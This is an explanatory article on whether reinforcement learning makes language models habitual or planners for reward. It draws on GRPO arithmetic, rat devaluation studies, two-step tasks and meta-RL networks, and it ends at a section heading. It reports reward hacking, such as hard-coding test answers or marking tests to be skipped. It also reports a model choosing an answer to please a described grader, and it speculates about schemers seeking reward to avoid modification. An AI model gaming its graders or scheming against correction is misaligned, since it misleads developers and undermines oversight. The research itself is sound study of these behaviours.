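# Model-free shaping and explicit planning for reward in language-model reinforcement learning

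## How reward acts on a language model during training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring process assigns the result a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make whatever scored well more likely. Researchers long used the method mainly for games and control problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) dates the earliest work of this kind on language models to 2019. After ChatGPT, reinforcement learning became a standard stage in making a chatbot. Before this stage, the network learns in pretraining to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, so it starts reinforcement learning with a good deal of knowledge, some of it about exams, software tests and machine learning itself.

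Some language models now write about how their work will be graded. During a coding task, for instance, a model may write that the hidden tests probably include an empty list. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that checkpoints of several leading models (copies saved partway through training) reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Such a remark could be a verbal habit that grew because it often accompanied good scores, or the model could be predicting what the grader will accept and choosing its answer on that basis. The way the score changes the network explains why training can in principle produce either.

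A policy maps what a system observes to the probabilities of its actions. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. Sampling tokens from the policy one after another produces a complete attempt at the task, often called a rollout or a completion.

The grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be a person, a test suite, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict what people would prefer. For mathematics and code, engineers often use an automatic check. One of Lambert's examples asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three unit tests check whether the function returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The answer earns a reward of 1 if all three pass and 0 if any fails.

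A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successes of training with automatically checkable rewards, and compares R1 with DeepSeek's V3 on a request for a short poem about a goldfish. V3 writes the poem immediately, while R1 first writes several paragraphs about imagery, rhyme and what the user wants. The policy generates this working token by token, just as it generates the poem, so training acts on both. This is true even when the grader checks only the final answer, which a mathematics checker can extract with a simple pattern match.

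### The policy-gradient update

The usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods. Write θ for the network's weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks token a after text s, and J for the expected reward. Training moves the weights a small step along the gradient of J, which is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

Here E is an average over attempts that the current policy generates, and the sum runs over the tokens of an attempt. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make token aₜ more probable at that point. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better the result was than a baseline. The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

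In Lambert's derivation, expected reward is the sum, over all possible attempts, of each attempt's probability times its reward. Only the probability depends on the weights, so differentiating the sum leaves the reward as a multiplier and doesn't require differentiating the grader. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum back into an average that one can estimate by sampling. The log-probability of an attempt splits into terms for the starting prompt, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The weights affect only the policy's choices, so the other terms drop out of the gradient. The algorithm therefore needs only sampled attempts and their scores, not an account of how the environment works or how the grader reaches its verdict.

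### One training step with four attempts

A popular version for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy generates a group of attempts at one prompt, and the grader scores each attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score to get the advantages, then uses them to update the weights. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below uses a variant described by Lambert that omits this division.

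Take a coding prompt and four attempts, two of which mention hidden tests somewhere in the chain of thought.

| Attempt | Mentions hidden tests? | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | No | Pass | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | No | Fail | 0 | −0.75 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The attempts that mention hidden tests receive a combined push of +0.5, and the other two receive a combined push of −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation would change these totals to about +1.15 and −1.15 but leave their signs the same.

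Suppose a toy policy has a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of mentioning hidden tests, and currently mentions them with probability p. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for an attempt that mentions them and −p for one that does not. Weighting by the advantages gives 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p, which equals 0.5 for any p, so the log-odds rise by half the step size. A real network has billions of weights that serve many purposes at once, so the effect on any one phrase is less predictable, but text that mentions hidden tests still tends to become a little more likely.

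A language model does not normally see its reward during training. The training program uses the reward to scale the update to the model's weights. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) describes this process from the model's side. The model starts an episode with no memory of earlier ones, acts, and stops, then starts another episode with slightly different weights. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit on command, rather than giving a dog a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent adjusts one network while a breeder chooses among many animals, but it correctly places the reward outside what the model observes. Engineers could write the score into the model's context, as a reader of Ringer's essay pointed out. A coding model can also learn something about the grader's criteria by running visible tests and reading their output, but that output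 does not include the reward used in the update.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains. In the example, the sentence about hidden tests in attempt 1 gets +0.25, and so do the code that passed, the variable names and the blank lines. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls this coarse credit assignment. As a result, a remark about graders can be reinforced by a success it did nothing to bring about. Other algorithms use a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, which is finer but still an estimate.

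Chance alone can do this. Suppose that mentioning hidden tests makes no difference, and every attempt passes with probability three-quarters. In a group with two attempts that mention the tests and two that don't, the attempts that mention them come out ahead about 27 per cent of the time, fall behind about 27 per cent of the time and tie otherwise. Over many groups these chance differences mostly cancel, whereas the effect of a real difference in pass rates accumulates over repeated updates. Within a single update, though, luck and a real advantage look identical. Larger groups help, and *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* describes another remedy, standardising scores across the whole training batch so that a handful of attempts does not set the scale.

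The update also depends on differences between the scores. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a common way to avoid this waste by collecting attempts with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updating only when the buffer is full. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a model can learn almost nothing from a group of largely wrong answers if the reward function scores them nearly alike. So how often a model passes matters less than which of its attempts score higher than the others on the same prompt.

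Clipping and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty limit how far training moves the policy. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has shifted by more than a set margin since the model generated the batch. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the network from which training started, although Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models omit it. Both limits apply to remarks about the grader in the same way as to any other text.

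### Model-free training and the policies it produces

Reinforcement-learning researchers divide methods into model-free and model-based, where "model" means a predictive model of the environment, not a language model. A model-free system learns or chooses from stored action tendencies or values, without predicting what its actions will lead to. A model-based system predicts the outcomes of its options and chooses by evaluating those outcomes. According to Hester and Stone, model-free methods update value estimates directly from experience, while model-based methods use experience to build a model of the domain and then plan over it.

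A delivery driver chooses in a model-free way when turning left at the church because that has always worked, and in a model-based way when consulting a mental map. A driver using the map will take another road as soon as they hear that the bridge is closed. *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, gives this as a reason for having a model, since knowledge of the other parts of a problem remains valid when one part changes. Psychologists test for the same difference with outcome devaluation, in which they change what an outcome is worth and look for an immediate change in behaviour.

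GRPO is a model-free training algorithm, since it strengthens or weakens tokens according to scores without predicting anything. The policy it trains can still plan, because a policy is only a mapping from observations to action probabilities, and anything from a lookup table to a long search can compute that mapping. If predicting consequences leads to better scores, a model-free update will strengthen the prediction along with everything else in the attempt.

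A reasoning model can do some of this computation visibly in its chain of thought. For example, it might write that the hidden tests will probably include an empty list, then write code to handle one. This appears to be a prediction about the grader followed by a choice that fits it, and a model-free algorithm may have made such passages common. Model-free training therefore doesn't imply that the model has only habits. It also doesn't follow from "training maximises reward" that the model is trying to get reward, as Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues.

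Model-free shaping is the basic process by which reward directly strengthens whatever computation preceded it. (It is unrelated to "reward shaping", the engineering practice of adding reward terms.) A system explicitly plans for reward when it chooses an action because it predicts that the action will be rewarded, so its choice changes when the prediction changes. Shaping happens to a policy during training, and it can produce a policy that plans for reward when it acts.

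### Four things called reward

A good deal of confusion in this area comes from the word "reward" itself, which people use for at least four things. In the Fibonacci task they are:

- the reward signal, which is the number, 1 or 0, that the training program uses to compute the update
- the grader's criteria, which are the three checks on the inputs 0, 1 and 10
- the model's belief about the criteria, for instance that the tests include very large inputs
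- success at the task, which is a function that returns the right Fibonacci number for any n.

The task, the criteria and the score can easily differ. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else meets the criteria but fails the task. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The score can also be wrong when the testing software crashes and gives a 0 to a correct function that meets the criteria.

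Training can reinforce a model's false belief about what earns reward. For example, a model might write that a hidden test checks negative inputs when none does, add a line to handle them, and pass. The update still reinforces the remark, because the algorithm never compares the belief with the scoring criteria. A represented reward, meaning an internal or written representation of what will score highly, may therefore be quite inaccurate.

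Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes the reward stored in a log file from the reward that the algorithm uses in the update. If an AI wanted a high reward in the log and edited only the log, it would succeed without making its behaviour any more likely in future. If its best available method were to make the test cases pass, training would reinforce the same desire, because passing raises both rewards. Whether training favours a given motive can therefore depend on how the AI is able to act on it.

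### Representing reward, acting on it and valuing it

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may reason about oversight and then ignore the grader's preferences or go against them. It may also act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down. They reserve the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

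One of their examples looks like such a case. They asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a seemingly stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The example is a strong illustration but weaker proof, because written reasoning often fails to match the final action, as the same researchers warn. Testing whether the answer changes when the model's belief about the grader changes would settle the matter.

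Reward hacking does not settle whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that has learned a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Such a model would score well by an unintended route without considering the grader. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, could behave impeccably as long as it believed good behaviour scored well.

A model might act on such beliefs because it values the grader's approval as an end. Or it might seek approval as a means to some other goal, for example to avoid modification or gain influence later. That goal can also be innocent, as when a model consults the likely tests because they are the best clue to what the user asked for. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use covers all these cases, and the model may behave the same way during training in each.

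Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think a trained model is more likely to seek approval as an end than as a step in a long-term scheme. A schemer needs extra reasoning to conclude that it should seek high scores only while they serve its larger goal. If high scores always serve that goal during training, the model never uses the conditional part and may lose it, which would leave a model that seeks scores for their own sake. This is a conjecture about what training preserves, and it applies only if the extra reasoning goes unused. A schemer that regularly reasoned from its larger goal to the need for a high score would be using it all the time.

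The central question is whether reinforcement learning has taught language models to represent reward and plan for it, or has mostly strengthened habits of thought and action that tended to precede high scores. Both can happen in one model, so the answer may differ between tasks and checkpoints. Models that do plan for reward may value it as an end or use it as a means to something else.

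## How experiments tell habit from planning in animals, people and simple agents

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food, or because pressing has become its automatic response to being in that box. The behaviour looks the same either way as long as the food keeps coming. Psychologists held theories of both kinds for most of the twentieth century. Outcome devaluation gave them a behavioural test for choosing between the two. They had made little progress without one, according to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006).

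### Pressing a lever for food that has lost its appeal

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For one group, they then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and over several pairings these rats developed an aversion to the pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the nausea at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those with the aversion pressed less than the comparison group, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005).

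The argument depends on the fact that no pellets arrived during this test. If they had, a rat with a pure habit could have pressed, tasted something nauseating and learned to press less. Without pellets, a rat that presses less has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Researchers have since applied the same logic to language models by changing what a model believes its grader prefers.

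Longer training can remove the effect. In 1982 Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 pellets, one per press, and then gave half the rats in each condition an aversion to the pellets. The rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than the others if they had earned 100 pellets, but at about the same rate if they had earned 500. When pellets became available again, the rats with the aversion pressed less regardless of their training, so the heavily trained ones had learned to dislike the pellets but had not used that knowledge when pressing earlier.

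Nelson describes follow-up experiments by Adams which suggest that this effect depends on more than the number of presses. One group of rats earned only 100 pellets but had to press as many times as the 500-pellet rats. They stayed sensitive to the pellets' value if the training took two days, but lost that sensitivity if it took ten. Another group ate hundreds of free pellets with the lever withdrawn and earned only about 100 by pressing. These rats also ignored the devaluation, which suggests that long exposure to the food was partly responsible.

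Whether a habit forms also depends on the reward schedule. A ratio schedule gives a reward after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more rewards. An interval schedule rewards the first press after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings few extra rewards. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that rats on ratio schedules stayed sensitive to devaluation while rats on interval schedules did not. Even long training on a ratio schedule may not produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues report that their rats' sensitivity to the outcome seemed to grow with training. Colwill and Rescorla likewise found no loss of sensitivity in overtrained rats that had several actions and rewards to choose from.

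Devaluation tests whether an animal uses the outcome's value, and a companion test checks whether it uses the connection between action and outcome. In 1998 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then added a sucrose solution that arrived at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

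### Whether an outcome's new worth must first be experienced

A rat can fail a devaluation test because it has not discovered that the outcome is worth less, rather than because it is acting from habit. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues summarise, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then fell ill. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. If sucrose had simply become a warning of illness, one pairing should have reduced pressing without the second tasting. Balleine and Dickinson coined the term "incentive learning" for the process in which an animal learns an outcome's current worth by consuming it.

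Changes in hunger give the same result. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much as before unless they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. After long training, this experience had no detectable effect at first, but more of it did reduce pressing. So some overtrained rats that seemed to press out of habit may have been acting on an outdated estimate of the food's value.

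Rescorla obtained a conflicting result in the 1990s, when pairing the food with illness just once reduced lever pressing and chain pulling without any further tasting. Balleine and colleagues thought that how close an action is to the food might explain the conflict. They trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, in one order or the other, for sucrose. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards and eight received it six hours later, too late to produce an aversion. In a test without sucrose the next day, the two groups did not differ on the first action, but the immediate group performed the second action much less. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and left the second unchanged.

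The salt-appetite experiment by Robinson and Berridge at the University of Michigan goes further. It used rats that had never lacked salt. A small stick popped out of the wall with a sound, then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a powerful craving for salt. When the stick next appeared, without the salt water, the rats rushed over and gnawed at it. They had never tasted salt while craving it, yet they reacted to its new value almost at once.

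These findings are easier to reconcile if immediate and distant outcomes affect behaviour differently. The salt arrived as soon as the stick withdrew, whereas a lever press is only the first of several steps towards food. Dickinson described a human example from a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning, still planning with the fruit's old value, he set off to find more watermelon and felt ill only when he neared the stalls.

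A devaluation result is therefore most informative when behaviour changes. If behaviour doesn't change, the experimenter still needs to check that the new value reached whatever process would do the planning.

### Rewards after a rare transition

The usual test in people is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In the version that *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* describes, a participant chooses between two rockets. Rocket A flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet 30 per cent, and rocket B does the reverse. On each planet the participant picks one of two aliens, which may pay out money. Each alien's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants can keep learning throughout the 201 trials.

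Suppose you choose rocket A, which rarely goes to purple, but this time it lands there and you get a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A led to a reward. A model-based learner switches to B, because B is the rocket that usually goes to purple.

Suppose both rockets and both planets start with an estimated value of 0.5, and each result moves an estimate one-fifth of the way towards 1 for a payment or 0 for none. After purple pays, the model-free learner raises A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5, so it stays with A. The model-based learner raises purple to 0.6 and calculates the rockets' values from the planets' values. A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it switches to B. If purple had paid nothing, the model-free learner would have switched and the model-based learner would have stayed.

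| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, paid | Stays | Stays |
| Common transition, not paid | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, paid | Stays | Switches |
| Rare transition, not paid | Switches | Stays |

These are tendencies over many trials, since real choices are noisy. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found both model-free and model-based influences on people's choices. They also scanned the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity tracks the gap between expected and received reward. Researchers had linked this signal to model-free learning, but it reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched their influence on choices. This challenges the idea that the two systems are fully separate.

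Someone who can plan may still get a low planning score on this task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance on the original version, so a participant who repeats whatever worked may be sensibly avoiding effort.

A high planning score is also ambiguous. In 2015 Akam, Costa and Dayan pointed out that a model-free learner can produce the planner's pattern if its "state" includes which planet it reached on the last trial and whether it was rewarded there. Because the aliens' odds drift slowly, a planet that gave a reward last time is probably still good, so rocket B tends to do better after a reward on the purple planet. The learner can discover this by trial and error. It then switches rockets after a rare transition leads to a reward, exactly as a planner would, although it has only a short list of responses and no map of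 where the rockets go. This problem is serious for recurrent networks, which carry information from one trial to the next.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines how planning can also look like habit. Someone might treat "rocket A, then the left-hand alien" as a single unit and repeat the whole unit after it earns a reward. They would then repeat the first choice after a reward that followed a rare transition, even if they had chosen the unit by planning.

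One way to separate these explanations is to tell the participant that the rockets have swapped destinations. A planner can adjust on the next choice, while a learner that relies on a list of responses needs new trial and error.

### Where reward enters the calculation

Simple artificial agents show what the behavioural tests are trying to detect, because their workings are open to inspection. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each action it applies the update

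Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, α sets the size of the step and γ discounts later rewards. The reward affects the stored value during learning. When the agent chooses, it only looks up the values and picks the highest.

In tree search the agent predicts where each action leads, then where the next action leads, and evaluates the results. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, write the value of an action in such a planner as

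Q(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [ R̂(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, and the hats mark estimates. R̂ is the agent's own estimate of how rewarding a state is. The agent uses R̂ when it chooses, so changing R̂ changes the choice without further practice, which makes R̂ a represented reward.

Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1991, combines learning and planning. *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards* (Krueger and Griffiths, 2018) describes an agent that records each action and its reward in a model, then repeatedly picks past actions at random and replays them, updating its Q-values as though they had just happened. When the agent acts, it still only looks up Q-values, so planning affects its behaviour only after replay has updated them.

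The successor representation stores, for each action, how often the agent can expect to visit each state afterwards, with later visits discounted. Call this M(s, a, s′). The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R̂(s′)

Like planning, the method keeps reward separate until the moment of choice, so the agent responds immediately when an outcome changes value. But M is a stored summary of where the agent's past behaviour led, so if a route closes, M stays wrong until the agent relearns it. The method therefore falls between the two classes, and an agent using it can pass a devaluation test without searching through any future steps.

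*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the lever experiment as a chain in which the agent presses the lever, enters the food tray and receives a reward of 1, which drops to −1 after the poisoning. The table shows how each agent responds when the reward drops, and when the agent learns, away from the lever, that the tray no longer holds food.

| Method | Food becomes aversive | Tray no longer holds food |
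|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Keeps pressing until new experience lowers the value | Keeps pressing until new experience lowers the value |
| Dyna | Stops after enough replay | Stops after enough replay |
| Successor representation | Stops at once | Keeps pressing until it relearns M |
| Tree search | Stops at once | Stops at once |

Krueger and Griffiths add another combination, in which a planner changes the reward that a model-free learner trains on. The planner adds small bonuses for moving towards the goal and small penalties for moving away, and they suggest that guilt after breaking a diet might work like such a penalty. In a simulated maze whose exit was 24 steps from the start, 24 rounds of advance calculation produced bonuses that let the learner find the shortest path on its first attempt.

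The planning agent's R̂ estimates the same quantity that trains its model-free counterpart, whereas the experiments on rats and people don't show that they plan for the dopamine release that adjusts connections in their brains. A rat that stops pressing for poisoned pellets has shown that it anticipates pellets, and a person in the two-step task anticipates money. Language models raise the same ambiguity, since a model might plan to write working code, to pass the tests or to obtain the score. A change in behaviour after devaluation would identify the target only if the experiment had changed one of these and left the others alone.

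### Which system takes control

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both a planner and a model-free system, and that the more certain of the two controls behavior. Early in training the planner is more certain, because it can combine a few observations into a prediction, while model-free values need many trials to settle. After long practice the model-free values become reliable, but the planner still makes errors whenever it calculates over many steps, so control passes to habit. This explains Adams's result with 100 and 500 pellets. It also predicts that actions close to the food will stay sensitive for longer, because they require less calculation.

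Lesion studies in rats support at least part of this account. Nelson describes work by Killcross and Coutureau in which damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex left rats insensitive to devaluation even after brief training. Damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area kept rats sensitive even after long training. Switching off the infralimbic area in rats that had already formed the habit restored their sensitivity. The overtrained rats had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, even though they no longer acted on it.

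Control need not shift between planning and habit all at once. Farrell and Toyoizumi simulated a planner that could remember only a few transitions and relied on stored model-free values elsewhere. Remembering the paths that led to the current reward worked better while the reward stayed in place, but remembering the choices nearest the starting point was better just after it moved.

Shifting people to habit has been much harder. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. Klossek and colleagues had more success with young children, who performed actions to watch video clips. Once the children were bored with one clip, those who had trained with both actions available chose the action for the other clip. Those who had trained on one action at a time chose both equally, although they had performed each action as often as the first group during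 training. This result fits Dickinson's view that having a choice keeps the link between action and outcome apparent. It also suggests that the amount of training is a poor guide to whether behaviour is habitual, at least in humans.

### The habit of goals

Cushman and Morris proposed in 2015 that people can have habits of goals as well as the habits of action discussed so far. In their account, past reward makes a person likely to adopt a goal in a given situation, and the person then plans how to reach it. *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who exercises out of habit but still has to think about how to get to an unfamiliar gym.

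Ballard and colleagues tested the idea on 86 people, who judged moving coloured shapes by one of three rules (colour, shape or direction of motion). Correct answers were rewarded 85 per cent of the time under one rule and 15 per cent of the time under the other two. Because all three rules used the same two keys, reward could not simply strengthen one key press. Participants became more accurate on the frequently rewarded rule, and their odds of a correct answer on it remained about 15 per cent higher in a later phase in which they knew there would be no rewards. A habit should also have made it harder to switch to the other rules, but the study found no reliable sign of that. Reward had a lasting effect on how well people carried out a goal, but perhaps did not create a habit in the strict sense.

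The proposal matters for language models because model-free reinforcement and planning could play different roles in the same behaviour. Training could make a model habitually adopt the goal of passing hidden tests, and the model could then use reasoning to work out what those tests contain. Such a model would change its code as soon as it learned that the tests had changed, but it might keep trying to pass them even after learning that passing no longer earned reward.

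## Networks that learn to plan although they are trained without a model

Suppose a neural network repeatedly chooses between a left arm and a right arm, like a gambler at two slot machines. One arm pays out on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent, and occasionally these rates swap. Two networks trained on this task with the same model-free algorithm can behave quite differently after a swap.

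A network that receives no input can store only a tendency to go left or right, so if the left arm is good during training, it learns to go left. If training stops and the arms then swap, it will keep choosing left indefinitely. Even if training resumes, it recovers slowly, because the average policy-gradient update to the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing left. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent but about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent, so the first corrections to a network that almost always chooses left are about 25 times smaller than the corrections to an undecided one.

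A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Suppose it also receives its last choice and the resulting payout as inputs, and that the arms swap often enough during training for it to learn how likely a swap is. Its weights are then frozen. The left arm has been paying well, but then fails several times in a row. Before the failures, the odds that the arms had just swapped were 2 to 98. The left arm fails 80 per cent of the time if they have swapped and 20 per cent if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four.

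| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap | Expected payout, left | Expected payout, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 : 98 | 2% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 8 : 98 | 8% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32 : 98 | 25% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 128 : 98 | 57% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The frozen network should switch after the third failure. This calculation ignores the small chance of a swap partway through the failures. Trying the right arm sooner as an experiment would gain nothing, because a failure on one arm is as informative as a payout on the other. A real network might come close to this ideal because, according to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a recurrent network whose training has fully converged mimics the best possible Bayesian learner with no further change to its weights.

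A network that switches after three failures has used reward as information, but it may not have calculated any probabilities. A payout between failures divides the odds by four, which cancels one failure, so the network could make nearly the same choices by counting failures against payouts and switching at a threshold. Critics of Turner's essay still cite cases like this one because a model-free algorithm has produced a policy that adapts to reward as it arrives.

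### Learning to learn from reward

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks of this kind. They call the method deep meta-reinforcement learning because a slow algorithm adjusts the weights over many tasks until the network can learn each new task quickly by updating its hidden state.

Most of their experiments used a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 48 hidden units. At each step it received its last action, the resulting reward and usually the step number. Each episode presented a new task from the same family and began with a fresh hidden state. Wang and colleagues trained the network with advantage actor-critic, a model-free policy-gradient method that learns its own baseline. For the tests, they set the learning rate to zero, so the network had to hold anything it learned during an episode in its hidden state.

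In the simplest experiment, each of two arms had a random probability of giving a reward, which stayed fixed for an episode of 100 choices. After 20,000 training episodes, the best networks lost less reward on new pairs of arms than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. Without the reward in the input, performance fell to chance. Training still used the reward to adjust the weights, but the weights could not encode which arm was better in a new episode.

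Another experiment resembled the switching-arm example. Each arm's chance of giving a reward changed during an episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The history of rewards was the only evidence of which kind of episode it was. The frozen network outperformed a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. Its choices also implied a higher learning rate when the chances changed quickly, so it had learned to adjust how much weight it gave recent rewards.

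The network could also give up immediate reward for information. In one task it had five pulls on 11 arms. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount identifying the arm that gave 5. Pulling this informative arm first yields 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random pull among the others, but the remaining four pulls can then yield 5 each, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until the best one is found yields an expected total of 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then used what it had learned. Since the informative arm was always in the same position, the first pull could have been a habit, but the second had to depend on the reward the network had just received.

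Wang and colleagues then tested the network on the two-step task. In terms of the earlier rockets and planets, each rocket flew to its usual planet 75 per cent of the time. One planet gave a reward on 90 per cent of visits and the other on 10 per cent, and the better planet was chosen at random at the start of each episode. The rocket that usually reached the better planet therefore led to a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the other rocket with probability 0.30. With its weights frozen, the network tended to change rockets after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a planner would. Without the reward input, its performance again fell to chance.

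This result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the objection by Akam, Costa and Dayan applies here too. The rockets' usual destinations never changed during training, so the network could have relied on a short list of responses. A failure after swapping the destinations would also be hard to interpret, since the network might fail simply because it had never experienced such a swap.

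A task based on Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys gives clearer evidence against stored values. In each test episode, the network repeatedly chose between the same two new photographs, one worth 1 and the other −1, with their sides shuffled. From the second trial onwards, the successful networks always chose the rewarded photograph, even when their first choice had been wrong. After a wrong first choice, they switched to a photograph they had never been rewarded for choosing, so no stored value for that photograph can explain the switch. However, even with the best architecture and settings, only 43 per cent of training runs reached the highest level of performance.

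### Rewards in a language model's context

An experimenter can also give a language model rewards as input, by putting its earlier responses and their scores in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) did this over many rounds, with each new prompt containing all the earlier responses and their numerical scores. Responses improved as this record grew, even when the model scored them itself. Song and colleagues conclude that language models can do reinforcement learning while their weights stay fixed.

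But earlier attempts might help a model even without the scores. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026) by keeping the attempts and changing the rewards. Their main experiments used Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on coding problems and a text-based science game. With a record of its earlier attempts, the model did better than when it made independent attempts, and the improvement was about the same whether the rewards were correct, random or missing. Reversing the rewards, so that the worst attempts had the best scores, made the model slightly worse on the coding problems, but it still did clearly better than with no record.

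Kwon and colleagues also gave six models a fixed set of five attempts at each coding problem. Correct rewards beat independent attempts, random rewards and reversed rewards in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. This count is a coarse measure, since a tie counts as no effect of reward, and in 213 of the combinations there was no improvement to explain.

A finer measurement did detect an effect of the rewards. The researchers gave Qwen ten earlier programs for each problem, sampled 500 new ones, and measured how often it repeated an earlier one. Without rewards, it repeated the worst program 3.1 per cent of the time and the best 1.8 per cent. Adding the correct rewards changed these figures to 2.5 and 3.0 per cent, as reinforcement learning would predict, and reversing the reward on either program undid most of the change. But the rewards changed a program's log-probability at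 most about 14 per cent as much as including the program in the prompt did. Moving the best program to the end of the prompt raised its repetition rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent, so the order of the examples mattered more than their scores.

Song's finding that responses improve is compatible with these results, but Kwon's controls suggest that imitation may account for much of such improvement. The contrast with Wang's networks makes sense because those networks trained on thousands of episodes that they could not solve without the reward input. Training a language model on similar tasks might make it more sensitive to reward. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters. A bare number next to an old program also gives a model less information than a description of what the grader wants, so a model could ignore the number and still respond to the description.

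### Planning in Sokoban

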